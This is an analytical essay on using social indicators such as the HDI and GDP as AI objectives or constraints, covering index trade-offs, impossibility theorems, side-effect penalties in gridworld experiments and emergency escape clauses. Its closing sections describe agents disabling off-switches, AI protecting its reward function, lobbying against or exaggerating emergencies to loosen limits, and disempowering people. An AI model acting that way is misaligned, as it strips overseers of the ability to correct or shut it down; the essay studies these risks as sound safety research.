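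Expected years are the years of schooling a child starting school today can expect, and mean years are the average that adults have completed. Income per person, *y*, is in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The logarithm makes an extra dollar count for less as people get richer, and income above $75,000 adds nothing. In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. It scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gave it an HDI of 0.515.

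The reference values seem not to have changed since. They reproduce India's latest score to within rounding when applied to the country's figures in Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026).

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. Suppose life expectancy in a country falls from 70 to 60 while schooling stays the same. The health score drops by a fifth, so the income score must rise by a quarter to make up for it.

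| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 70 | 60 |
| Income per person | $5,300 | $14,300 |
| Health score, *H* | 0.769 | 0.615 |
| Education score, *E* | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Income score, *S* | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| **HDI** | **0.652** | **0.652** |

An AI with the HDI as its target would have no preference between these two situations, and a floor under the HDI would not reflect the ten lost years.

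The exchange rate also differs between countries. In Benin, about $360 more per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000, it would take about $6,600, or 18 times as much.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised such trade-offs in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), first circulated in 2010. That year UNDP began multiplying the three scores instead of averaging them, so that countries could no longer swap one for another at a constant rate. When scores are multiplied, better health adds less to the total where income and schooling are low. Ravallion found that the change had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and thought most users wouldn't notice. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*,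 he called the reduced weight puzzling, because UNDP had clearly meant its reports to encourage governments to value health.

He also found that extra schooling counted for many times its economic return in the new index. This still seems to be true under the current formula. One more year of average schooling in Benin raises the HDI as much as a 36 percent rise in income, whereas economists commonly estimate that a year of schooling raises earnings by around 10 percent. The extra year of schooling would also offset a fall of about three years in life expectancy in the HDI.

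Francisco Rodríguez defended the index against these criticisms, arguing that the trade-offs are not relevant to it and that it is even incorrect to calculate the money value of a year of life from the formula. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez also considered the old index deficient because its trade-offs were constant, which can't have been a defect if trade-offs don't matter.

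Rodríguez's position is reasonable for somebody who only wants to compare countries, because comparing them doesn't require anyone to give up years of life. It fails for an AI that maximises the index, because the AI would act on the trade-offs implied by the index whenever a plan exchanged one component for another.

A better formula may exist, but even specialists have trouble finding one. Ravallion proposed an alternative from a family of indices devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. The paper traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. A designer would need to check both the trade-offs and the rankings to find these faults.

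### What averages hide

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission observed that average income can rise while most people become worse off. Suppose five households earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000. If the first four each lose $2,000 and the richest gains $58,000, the average rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The commission recommended giving more prominence to the median, which is the income of the household in the middle. In this example, the median falls from $30,000 to $28,000.

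UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI adjusted for inequality. It reduces each score by a factor that compares two kinds of average:

*A* = 1 − *g*/*μ*

Here *μ* is the ordinary average and *g* is the geometric mean, which is lower the more unequal the values are. For two people earning $10,000 and $40,000, *μ* is $25,000 and *g* is $20,000, so *A* is 0.2 and the income score falls by a fifth. *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that adjusting for inequality lowers India's HDI from 0.700 to 0.490, a loss of 30 percent, compared with a global average loss of 21.5 percent.

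Even the adjusted index can't show whether the same people are badly off in every respect. Suppose one of two people has little schooling and the other has a low income. If one person had both disadvantages instead, the adjusted index would be the same. UNDP acknowledges this limitation. To remove it, statisticians would need a single survey that collects all the data on each person, which many countries don't have.

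Averages can also improve while more people become poor. The global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, but the number of people in multidimensional poverty, who lack several basics such as schooling, clean water or adequate food, rose for the first time since measurement began in 2010 (Xinhua, *Global human development progress hits historic low*, 2026).

Better data can recover much of the detail lost in an average. UNDP's *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI* (2026) describes a way to estimate the index for small areas, including places where local statistics are scarce. An AI given these estimates would have information about a failing district inside a prosperous country, but it would still need a rule for how much that district should count.

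### Different values on one scale

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced a separate index of people's relationship with nature. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it and those with very high human development average 0.61, but for different reasons. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and do less damage to the environment, while richer countries offer more public open space in cities and protect habitats better. Someone choosing between these ways of living would learn almost nothing from the two scores.

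This problem comes from ranking unlike things, so more detailed statistics would not solve it. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that some sets of plausible ethical principles cannot all hold in any complete ranking of populations. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* applies such results to AI. An AI's objective is such a ranking, so it must violate at least one of the principles.

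In the simplest of these theorems, welfare is a number that measures how well a person's life goes, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living. We can compare four possible worlds.

| World | Population | Why it is at least as good as the world above |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 million people at welfare 100 | |
| X | The same million at 101, plus 999 million at 1 | The original people gain, and the added lives are worth living |
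| Y | 1 billion people at 2 | Equality and the gains of the many outweigh the losses of the few |
| Z | 1 billion people at 3 | Everyone is better off than in Y, so Z is strictly better |

The step from X to Y uses a principle of aversion to inequality, under which the gains outweigh the losses if the badly off group is large enough. In the table, 999 million is assumed to be enough.

The steps in the table, taken from top to bottom, imply that Z is better than W. But according to a fourth principle, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large. If W is that very happy population, it is at least as good as Z. Each principle looks reasonable, but together they imply that W is better than itself.

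An AI that maximised total welfare would choose Z and break the fourth principle. One that maximised average welfare would rank X far below W, because adding people with modest lives lowers the average from 100 to 1.1. The HDI also uses averages, so such an addition would lower it too.

Eckersley argues that smaller decisions already involve the same tensions, even if today's AI systems don't choose how many people will exist. Software that allocates doctors' time, for example, implicitly weighs length of life, quality of life and fertility across many patients. He also doubts that an AI could avoid the problem by learning its objective from people, because if the training produces one complete ranking, that ranking must break a principle as well.

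The theorem concerns welfare and population size. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise between freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods, and some such results exist for fairness. It is too early to conclude that every wellbeing index faces an equally strict impossibility.

### Objectives that remain uncertain

Eckersley proposes letting the AI leave some comparisons open. In one version, the AI can judge that one outcome is better, that two are equal, or that it cannot compare them. He proves that the AI must leave at least two comparisons open in a cycle like the one above. If it declined to compare only W and Z, the remaining comparisons would still imply that Z is better.

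In another version, the AI gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that X is better than W. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle must add up to at least 100 percent. At least one probability must therefore be 25 percent or higher. For a cycle with *n* + 1 steps, at least one must be 1/(*n* + 1) or higher.

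The AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act if it judged one option 70% likely to be best and the other 30%, but ask people if the split were 55% to 45%. It could also do nothing, choose at random or look for a plan that is clearly better. He admits none of these is ideal. The people it asks face the same conflict of principles, and in an emergency doing nothing may be the worst choice.

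He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the exception could be large, because people who might switch an AI off threaten nearly every objective it could have. The case that uncertain agents won't disempower people is stronger for an AI that expects to learn from people which objective is right, since it then has a reason to keep them able to answer.

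### What nobody records

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify societies to administer them, and often destroy practical knowledge that their records leave out. His first example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted a steady income from timber, so they learned to estimate how much wood a forest held and how much it would yield each year. Their tables left out insects, fungi, undergrowth and the plants that villagers used for food, fodder and medicine.

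Foresters then remade the forests to match the tables. They replaced the old mixture of trees with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The first generation grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The trouble became clear only after the second planting, about a century after the first. Growth declined, and storms and pests did more damage to the uniform stands. Foresters later tried to replace what they had removed by putting up nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies.

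The timber counts were accurate, and for decades they showed success. The damage came when people rebuilt the forest to fit the simplified picture the counts gave. Scott's examples show how a measured quantity can depend on things that no statistician thought to record. They are mostly failures, so they don't show how often simplification goes wrong, and public health has gained a great deal from simple counts of deaths.

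Finer measurement helps less with omitted indicators than it does with averages. A satellite map of the HDI shows life expectancy, schooling and income in more places, but it doesn't add a fourth indicator. Someone first has to know what else matters, and that person may be a villager whom no official consults.

### When people adopt the measure as their own goal

A simplified measure can also change what people want, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In one of his examples, someone buys a step counter to become healthier but ends up caring about the number of steps, even when swimming or rest would do more good. In another, applicants to American law schools once had to decide what kind of legal education they wanted, but now they can all rely on the same magazine ranking.

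Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking a goal that people still have, so they can notice the gap and complain. In value capture, people replace that goal with a narrower one that matches the measure. If citizens came to think of a good society as one with a high index, they would have no complaint against an AI that achieved a high index.

International indices are meant to have some influence on people's goals. Alkire observes in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions create them to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. India's Human Development Index score rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025, which moved it across UNDP's line between "medium" and "high" human development. UNDP called this a significant milestone and India's health minister welcomed it, though the country's rank stayed at 127th. This shows that a rise of 0.001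 can attract official attention, but it is weak evidence of value capture because the minister also pointed to falling maternal mortality.

Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort values, but adds that people sometimes need metrics to make any decision when their real values are too complicated to measure. A health ministry, for example, would do its job worse if it refused to count deaths because it might focus too much on the number.

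### Dashboards and chosen weights

One remedy is to keep the indicators separate on a dashboard, as IEEE 7010 does. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi wanted separate measures of present wellbeing and of whether it can last. They compared a single figure for both to a car meter that added the speed to the remaining fuel, from which the driver could read neither. UNDP similarly keeps its new index of nature apart from the HDI.

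A dashboard prevents a rise in income from hiding a fall in life expectancy, but it doesn't determine which plan an AI should choose. The AI could follow a rule of preferring one plan to another only when it is better on every indicator, but this rule would seldom settle the choice. If two plans differ at random on three independent indicators, one plan will be better on all three 25 percent of the time. With twelve indicators, the number of domains in IEEE 7010, this happens about once in 2,000 comparisons. Real indicators often improve together, so the true figure would be higher. In the remaining cases, someone has to weigh the losses against the gains, and a dashboard works best when a person does this.

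The people affected could also set the weights themselves. This is fairer than leaving the choice to engineers or economists, but it may produce a result that no one supports. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each divide 100 points among three goals.

| | Health | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| **Average** | **33.3** | **33.3** | **33.3** |

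The average gives every goal the same weight, as the HDI does, although all three people reject equal weights. Majority voting can't rank the goals either, because two of the three people rank health above schooling, two rank schooling above income, and two rank income above health.

Agreeing on weights also leaves much of the formula undecided. People who agreed to equal weights might not realise that, once the scores are multiplied, a year of schooling could make up for losing three years of life. Asking them directly about such exchanges would answer Ravallion's complaint that the trade-offs are hidden. But it would still leave out people who are too young to take part or not yet born, whom an AI's choices may affect most.

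### How much detail an alarm needs

Defenders of the canary rationale can accept most of this criticism, because an alarm only has to recognise terrible societies, not rank good ones.

Using indicators as alarms fully answers Ravallion's criticism, provided designers watch the components and ignore the index. A fall in life expectancy from 70 to 60 would set off an alarm whatever happened to income. Alarms also solve most of the problem of conflicting values, since designers can set them without deciding whether W or Z is the better world. The conflict returns only when every available plan would set off the alarm and the AI or its overseers must choose the least bad one.

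The reply is weaker against the criticism of averages. If 1 percent of a country's people lost 30 years of life expectancy, the national figure would fall by only about 0.3 years, a drop that could also happen in an ordinary bad year. An alarm therefore needs separate figures for regions and groups, and even then it can miss a catastrophe in a group that the statistics don't count separately.

It helps least with Scott's criticism. Timber yields would have given poor warning of the German forests' decline, because they stayed high while the soil deteriorated. A society may likewise depend on skills, trust or habits of mutual help that nobody measures, and deaths and output may not change until a generation after these are lost. Value capture could make such a delay worse, because overseers who had come to equate steady indicators with safety would have little reason to ask villagers, nurses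 or teachers what the figures were missing.

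## Would the indicators harden into rigid constraints?

Putting an indicator in an AI's objective gives the AI a reason to avoid anything that would move the number, including changes that people want. When people only monitor the indicator, a false alarm just leads them to investigate.

Cancer causes about 10 million of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year. A complete cure would at first lower the world's death rate by about a sixth, from a little over 7 per 1,000 people to about 6. Covid-19 changed the rate by less, adding about 7.5 million deaths a year in 2020 and 2021. A penalty on every change in mortality would therefore be larger for curing cancer than for causing another pandemic of that size.

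Designers could penalise only rises in mortality. A one-sided penalty works less well for GDP, because people sometimes choose a fall. Suppose a country votes for a four-day week and output drops by 10 percent. An AI that must keep GDP within 3 percent of its earlier level would have to raise output by nearly 8 percent from its new level. It could run more machines, which people might welcome. It could also persuade people to work on Fridays, or use its influence to delay the law. All of these would satisfy the constraint, so the AI has no reason to prefer the one people would like best.

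### Three baselines

Whether the vote counts against the AI depends on the baseline. Research on side effects, meaning changes an AI makes that its task doesn't require, has compared three baselines: the world's starting state, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, and the world as it would be if the AI did nothing at that particular step.

| Baseline | People choose a four-day week without the AI's influence | The AI releases a cure for cancer |
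|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Penalty every year | Penalty every year |
| World without the AI | No penalty | Penalty every year |
| Inaction at each step | No penalty | One penalty, on release |

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested these baselines at the AI company DeepMind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They trained a simple learning agent in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earned a reward for reaching a goal square, which it could reach equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt.

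An agent with no penalty usually left a customer's sushi alone. When the agent was penalized for losing options relative to the starting state, it took the sushi away, because nobody can restore a dish once the customer has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. An AI that blocks a four-day week to keep GDP at its old level would be interfering with voters in the same way.

Using the world without the AI as the baseline removed the interference, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it caused a new problem in a second gridworld, where a vase would break if it reached the end of the belt. The agent earned its reward for lifting the vase off. In most versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back and let it break. The baseline world contained a broken vase, so the agent received a penalty at every step while the vase was intact. Krakovna and colleagues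 call this offsetting. An AI that had already earned its reward for curing cancer could similarly reduce its penalty by letting other deaths rise until the total was back to normal.

To prevent this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Each action counts once, when the agent takes it. The agent then compares its next action with a world that includes the rescued vase. They tested seven agents in five gridworlds. The agent with the starting-state baseline interfered with a moving pallet, and the agent with the no-AI baseline put the vase back. The stepwise agent with a good model of the world avoided both mistakes.

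### What inaction at each step misses

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by then it will break even if the agent does nothing. The agent can partly correct for this by simulating the future with and without each action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

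Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, though a useful one. The rule that stops an AI from undoing its good results can therefore also stop it from preventing harm that its earlier actions would cause.

A baseline of inaction is even less useful when an AI runs something that people depend on. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash and spill the coffee anyway, so the AI is not penalized for spilling it. If an AI ran a country's power grid and hospitals, doing nothing could be a disaster at any moment, so a good deal of harm would look acceptable by comparison.

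The 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the task. Its agent earns an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing. With an exact version of this reward, the agent caused no interference and no side effects in the four gridworlds where the researchers could run it. In the largest gridworld, they had to approximate the reward, and the agent caused about one side effect per run, compared with three without the extra reward. These tests did not include the vase on the conveyor belt, where a similar comparison had led to offsetting in the earlier work.

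The way a penalty measures change also matters. One measure in the 2018 experiments depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act made that impossible, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A fixed penalty for leaving a GDP band would have the same fault, because once output had fallen by 3.1 percent, the AI would incur no further penalty for letting it fall by 30 percent.

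### From gridworlds to language models

The gridworlds were simple enough for an agent to learn about nearly every situation. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. Their agent was penalized for changing its own ability to pursue one automatically generated goal. Across four tasks, it caused 28 to about 75 percent as much unwanted damage as an agent without the penalty. It earned 11 percent more reward in one task and less in another.

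Later work has kept the same basic comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline and penalises only harmful changes. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar comparison to software agents that make payments or edit databases. An action counts as a side effect if, compared with doing nothing at that step, it changes a part of the outside world listed in a contract and the agent cannot easily reverse the change. Using a list makes the comparison practical for a company's ledgers, but it misses harms that nobody thought to include.

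*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also shows that a penalty for harm can make language-model agents less helpful. In the experiment, agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. Penalising agents for harming that team reduced the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. The researchers then tried automatic feedback that reported errors caused by the agents' earlier changes. The results suggest that this feedback helped agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

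The experiment specified the group that might suffer, whereas an impact penalty is supposed to work when nobody has specified the harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing that case by measuring whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their task doesn't mention. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures remain hard to apply in open-ended settings because they require an AI to observe the full state of its environment. Nobody can observe the full state of a society. An AI could monitor statistics such as GDP instead, but it would then be protecting those statistics and might miss everything they leave out.

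### Finding a safe weight

Even with a good baseline, designers have to decide how heavily to weight the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight, *μ*, so large that the AI does nothing, and reducing it gradually until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because designers might lower *μ* a million times without effect, and the next reduction could take the AI past the safe range and into dangerous behaviour.

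The drug example shows how this could happen. Suppose the small drug programme is unavailable, so the AI can do nothing, run the careful programme (30 drugs and a two-year gain in life expectancy) or run the reckless one (50 drugs and a three-year loss). The AI loses *μ* points for each year that life expectancy rises or falls.

| Weight, *μ* | Do nothing | Careful programme | Reckless programme |
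|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **0** | −10 | −10 |
| 17 | **0** | −4 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | −2 | **2** |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | **20** |

As *μ* falls, the AI switches from doing nothing to running the reckless programme. No value of *μ* makes it choose the careful one, because the careful programme produces far fewer drugs but changes life expectancy almost as much, and the penalty applies even though that change is an improvement.

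Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that no useful action may count as low impact. People would report and discuss the fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict these effects, every value of *μ* would lead it either to do nothing or to have a large impact.

The experiments were more encouraging. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, some weights prevented damage and still let the agent finish its task. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious as the weight rose, and at the highest settings it stopped moving. But the researchers could test each setting many times, and the agent's failures did no harm. A system powerful enough to damage a society could do so the first time the weight was set wrong.

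### Exempting a wanted effect

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people usually know the good effect they want much better than the bad effects they fear. They therefore suggest leaving the wanted effect out of the penalty. In their simplest version, the AI sends a message *O*, and the penalty becomes

*R* = max |*P*(*V*|*X*, *O*) − *P*(*V*|¬*X*, *O*)|

As before, *V* is a list of values for the variables, and *X* means that the AI is on. Both sides of the comparison now assume that the same message was sent. A separate device sends random messages when the AI is off, so any message is possible in either case. The penalty doesn't cover what people do with the message, but it still covers the AI seizing a factory or copying itself elsewhere. The message itself could be dangerous, and the penalty doesn't protect against that.

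A safer version makes the exemption depend on a result. Suppose a company chooses one of 1,000 stocks and announces a success if that stock outperforms all the others. A random choice would succeed one time in 1,000. The AI's penalty compares a world where it chose the winning stock with one where somebody picked the same stock by luck. The company gets rich in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for that. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely a result that people could have reached by chance.

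This could answer the objection about cancer. If only one of 1,000 drug candidates cured cancer, the AI could select it and incur no penalty for the fall in mortality, because mortality would fall by the same amount in a world where someone picked that drug by luck. Any other large change would still count against the AI. But the method needs a reasonable chance of success without the AI. If a random search would find the cure only once in a trillion attempts, a world where it succeeded would be very strange, and so a poor standard of normality.

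An exemption is riskier when it covers people's own decisions. Suppose the penalty compares only worlds where the four-day week has become law. The AI would no longer have a reason to undo the law's effect on GDP, but it would also not be penalized for changing the chance that the law passes, since the comparison takes the vote as given. If a shorter week helped with its task, it could campaign for one without penalty.

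Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to split a task between two AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Each AI calculates one coordinate and cares only about worlds where the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI expects to have little impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The plan fails if the AIs can discover each other, because each would then face evidence it was built to disregard.

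### Target ranges

A range seems more flexible than a fixed level, since an AI has no reason to act while the indicator stays inside it, but its width is hard to choose. Output in the European Union fell by about 6 percent in 2020, the first year of Covid-19, and the four-day week lowers output by 10 percent. With a range wide enough to allow the shorter week, an AI would therefore have had no reason to respond to the fall in output during the pandemic. No width can separate the two cases, because they differ in whether people chose the change.

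Jobst Heitzig's group in Potsdam is working on AI systems that aim for a range without trying to maximise anything. *My lab’s small AI safety agenda* explains that in these aspiration-based designs, a client chooses a range for the expected total score, and the AI looks for any behaviour whose expected total falls within that range. In the simplest case, the client chooses a single value, and the AI calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect to achieve. If the value lies between them, the AI can always reach it on average by choosing randomly, with suitable probabilities, between an action that would lead to too little and one that would lead to too much.

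A plan can meet a target on average and still be unsafe. Suppose the target is 30 new drugs and the small programme is available again. The AI could run the careful programme, which produces 30. It could also run the small programme (20 drugs) with probability two-thirds and the reckless one (50 drugs) with probability one-third, which also averages 30. An AI with a target still has an advantage over a maximiser, because many plans meet the target and designers can add a rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the plan with the least impact or the most predictable result.

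One critic in the discussion of Heitzig's agenda argued that any highly capable agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous, so maximisation is the wrong thing to worry about. Even an AI that wanted only a billion paperclips might remove humanity to improve its odds of making them. Heitzig replied that his designs also set the desired probability of success well below 100 percent, so that the AI doesn't try to make success ever more certain. He accepts that giving up maximisation is only a start, but notes that people might survive an AI that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips. The lower probability target addresses the worry about odds, but whether an AI with a modest target would choose harmless means still depends on its rule for selecting among plans.

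### Can language models stay within a range?

An AI also has to stay within a range once people have set one. Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has built tests based on homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as its temperature near a healthy level. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), he and Joel Pyykkö designed simulated environments in which an agent needs food and drink but does badly if it consumes too much.

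*BioBlue* (2025), also led by Pihlakas, gave language models text versions of similar problems over long runs. The models often began well, which suggests that they understood the task. Later, at unpredictable points, some began to maximise a quantity they were supposed to hold steady, or pursued one objective and neglected the others. They usually didn't recover. The failures were most common when the models had to balance several objectives, as any AI looking after a society would have to do.

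Some runs succeeded to the end, and newer models may do better. The tests were far simpler than an economy, which makes the failures more worrying, but we can infer little from them about how often an AI would fail in practice. The failures do suggest that a short trial is poor evidence that an AI will keep an indicator within its range for years.

### Revising the limits on a schedule

People could also reset the limits regularly. If they moved the centre of the GDP range to the latest figure every January, the AI would have to resist the four-day week for a year at most. But repeated resetting can hide a slow decline. If output fell by 3 percent every year, it would pass each annual check and be 26 percent lower after ten years. A second, wider limit that people reset only once a decade would catch this, but it would also block some slow changes that they wanted.

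### When a pandemic met the EU's budget rules

The European Union has long experience with hard limits on economic indicators. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set reference values of 3 percent of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60 percent for its total debt. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, the two values are consistent, because a steady 3 percent deficit leads to a debt of about 3/5, or 60 percent, of GDP. If GDP grows by only 3 percent a year, the same deficit leads to a debt about as large as GDP. The limits thus reflected the growth that people expected when they wrote them.

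When the pandemic cut output in 2020, EU governments borrowed to pay for healthcare and to support workers and businesses, and their combined deficit reached nearly 7 percent of GDP. Keeping it within the EU's 3 percent limit would have required large tax rises or spending cuts that year. An AI that had to enforce the limit would have opposed that borrowing.

In 2011, the EU added a general escape clause to its rules that, when activated, lets governments depart from the normal requirements. The European Commission proposed using it for the first time in March 2020, and finance ministers agreed within days. The clause stayed in force until the end of 2023. Revised rules in 2024 kept the 3 and 60 percent figures but gave each country its own spending path.

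Officials had agreed on the procedure nine years before they needed it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants limits that can be suspended in an emergency. But the people who can relax a rule in an emergency can also relax it for convenience. In 2003, EU finance ministers declined to take the next disciplinary step against France and Germany, which had both broken the deficit limit.

### Who may change the rule?

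An AI's constraints would need a similar procedure, run by someone other than the AI. If the AI itself decided when an emergency justified lifting a limit, the limit would be no more reliable than the AI's judgement, and the AI could gain by exaggerating an emergency or causing one. A company that profits from the AI's work also has a reason to loosen its limits. Voters have a better claim than the company to decide on a four-day week, but they can't vote within hours when a constraint is blocking disaster relief. One solution is to let a small public body suspend a limit for a few weeks, after which the limit returns unless a legislature votes to change it.

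The AI may have its own reasons to resist changes to the indicators. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds that an agent that maximises a reward function also tends to protect that function, because a future version with a different function would score lower on the current one. If an AI's reward function includes a penalty for disturbing GDP, the AI can predict that removing the penalty would lead it to disturb GDP more in future. Its current function counts that as a loss, so it has a reason to oppose the removal. If the limit is instead a separate rule that blocks certain actions, loosening it would help the AI with its task, so the AI would have a reason to lobby for looser limits.

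The AI might also change the penalty by altering the forecasts behind it. Armstrong and Levinstein regard such goals as unstable, meaning that an agent will try to change them if it can. An AI could defend a limit that people want to remove, or abandon one they want to keep.

Turner and colleagues tested a simpler kind of resistance in *Conservative Agency*. An agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps, and staying on let it reach its goal. Agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, because staying on increased what they could do compared with being off. An agent that was penalized for changes in either direction, and could predict several steps ahead, left the switch alone. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the no-AI baseline, but not in another environment where the interruption left the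 agent stuck without ending the run.

This conflicts with the cancer example, where the penalty should ignore improvements. Designers could resolve the conflict with two penalties, one on rises in mortality and the other on any change in the AI's own power. But the agents in the off-switch tests couldn't argue with anyone. An AI that left its switch alone might still try to persuade the people deciding whether to revise its limits, and its advice about GDP could be the best they had.
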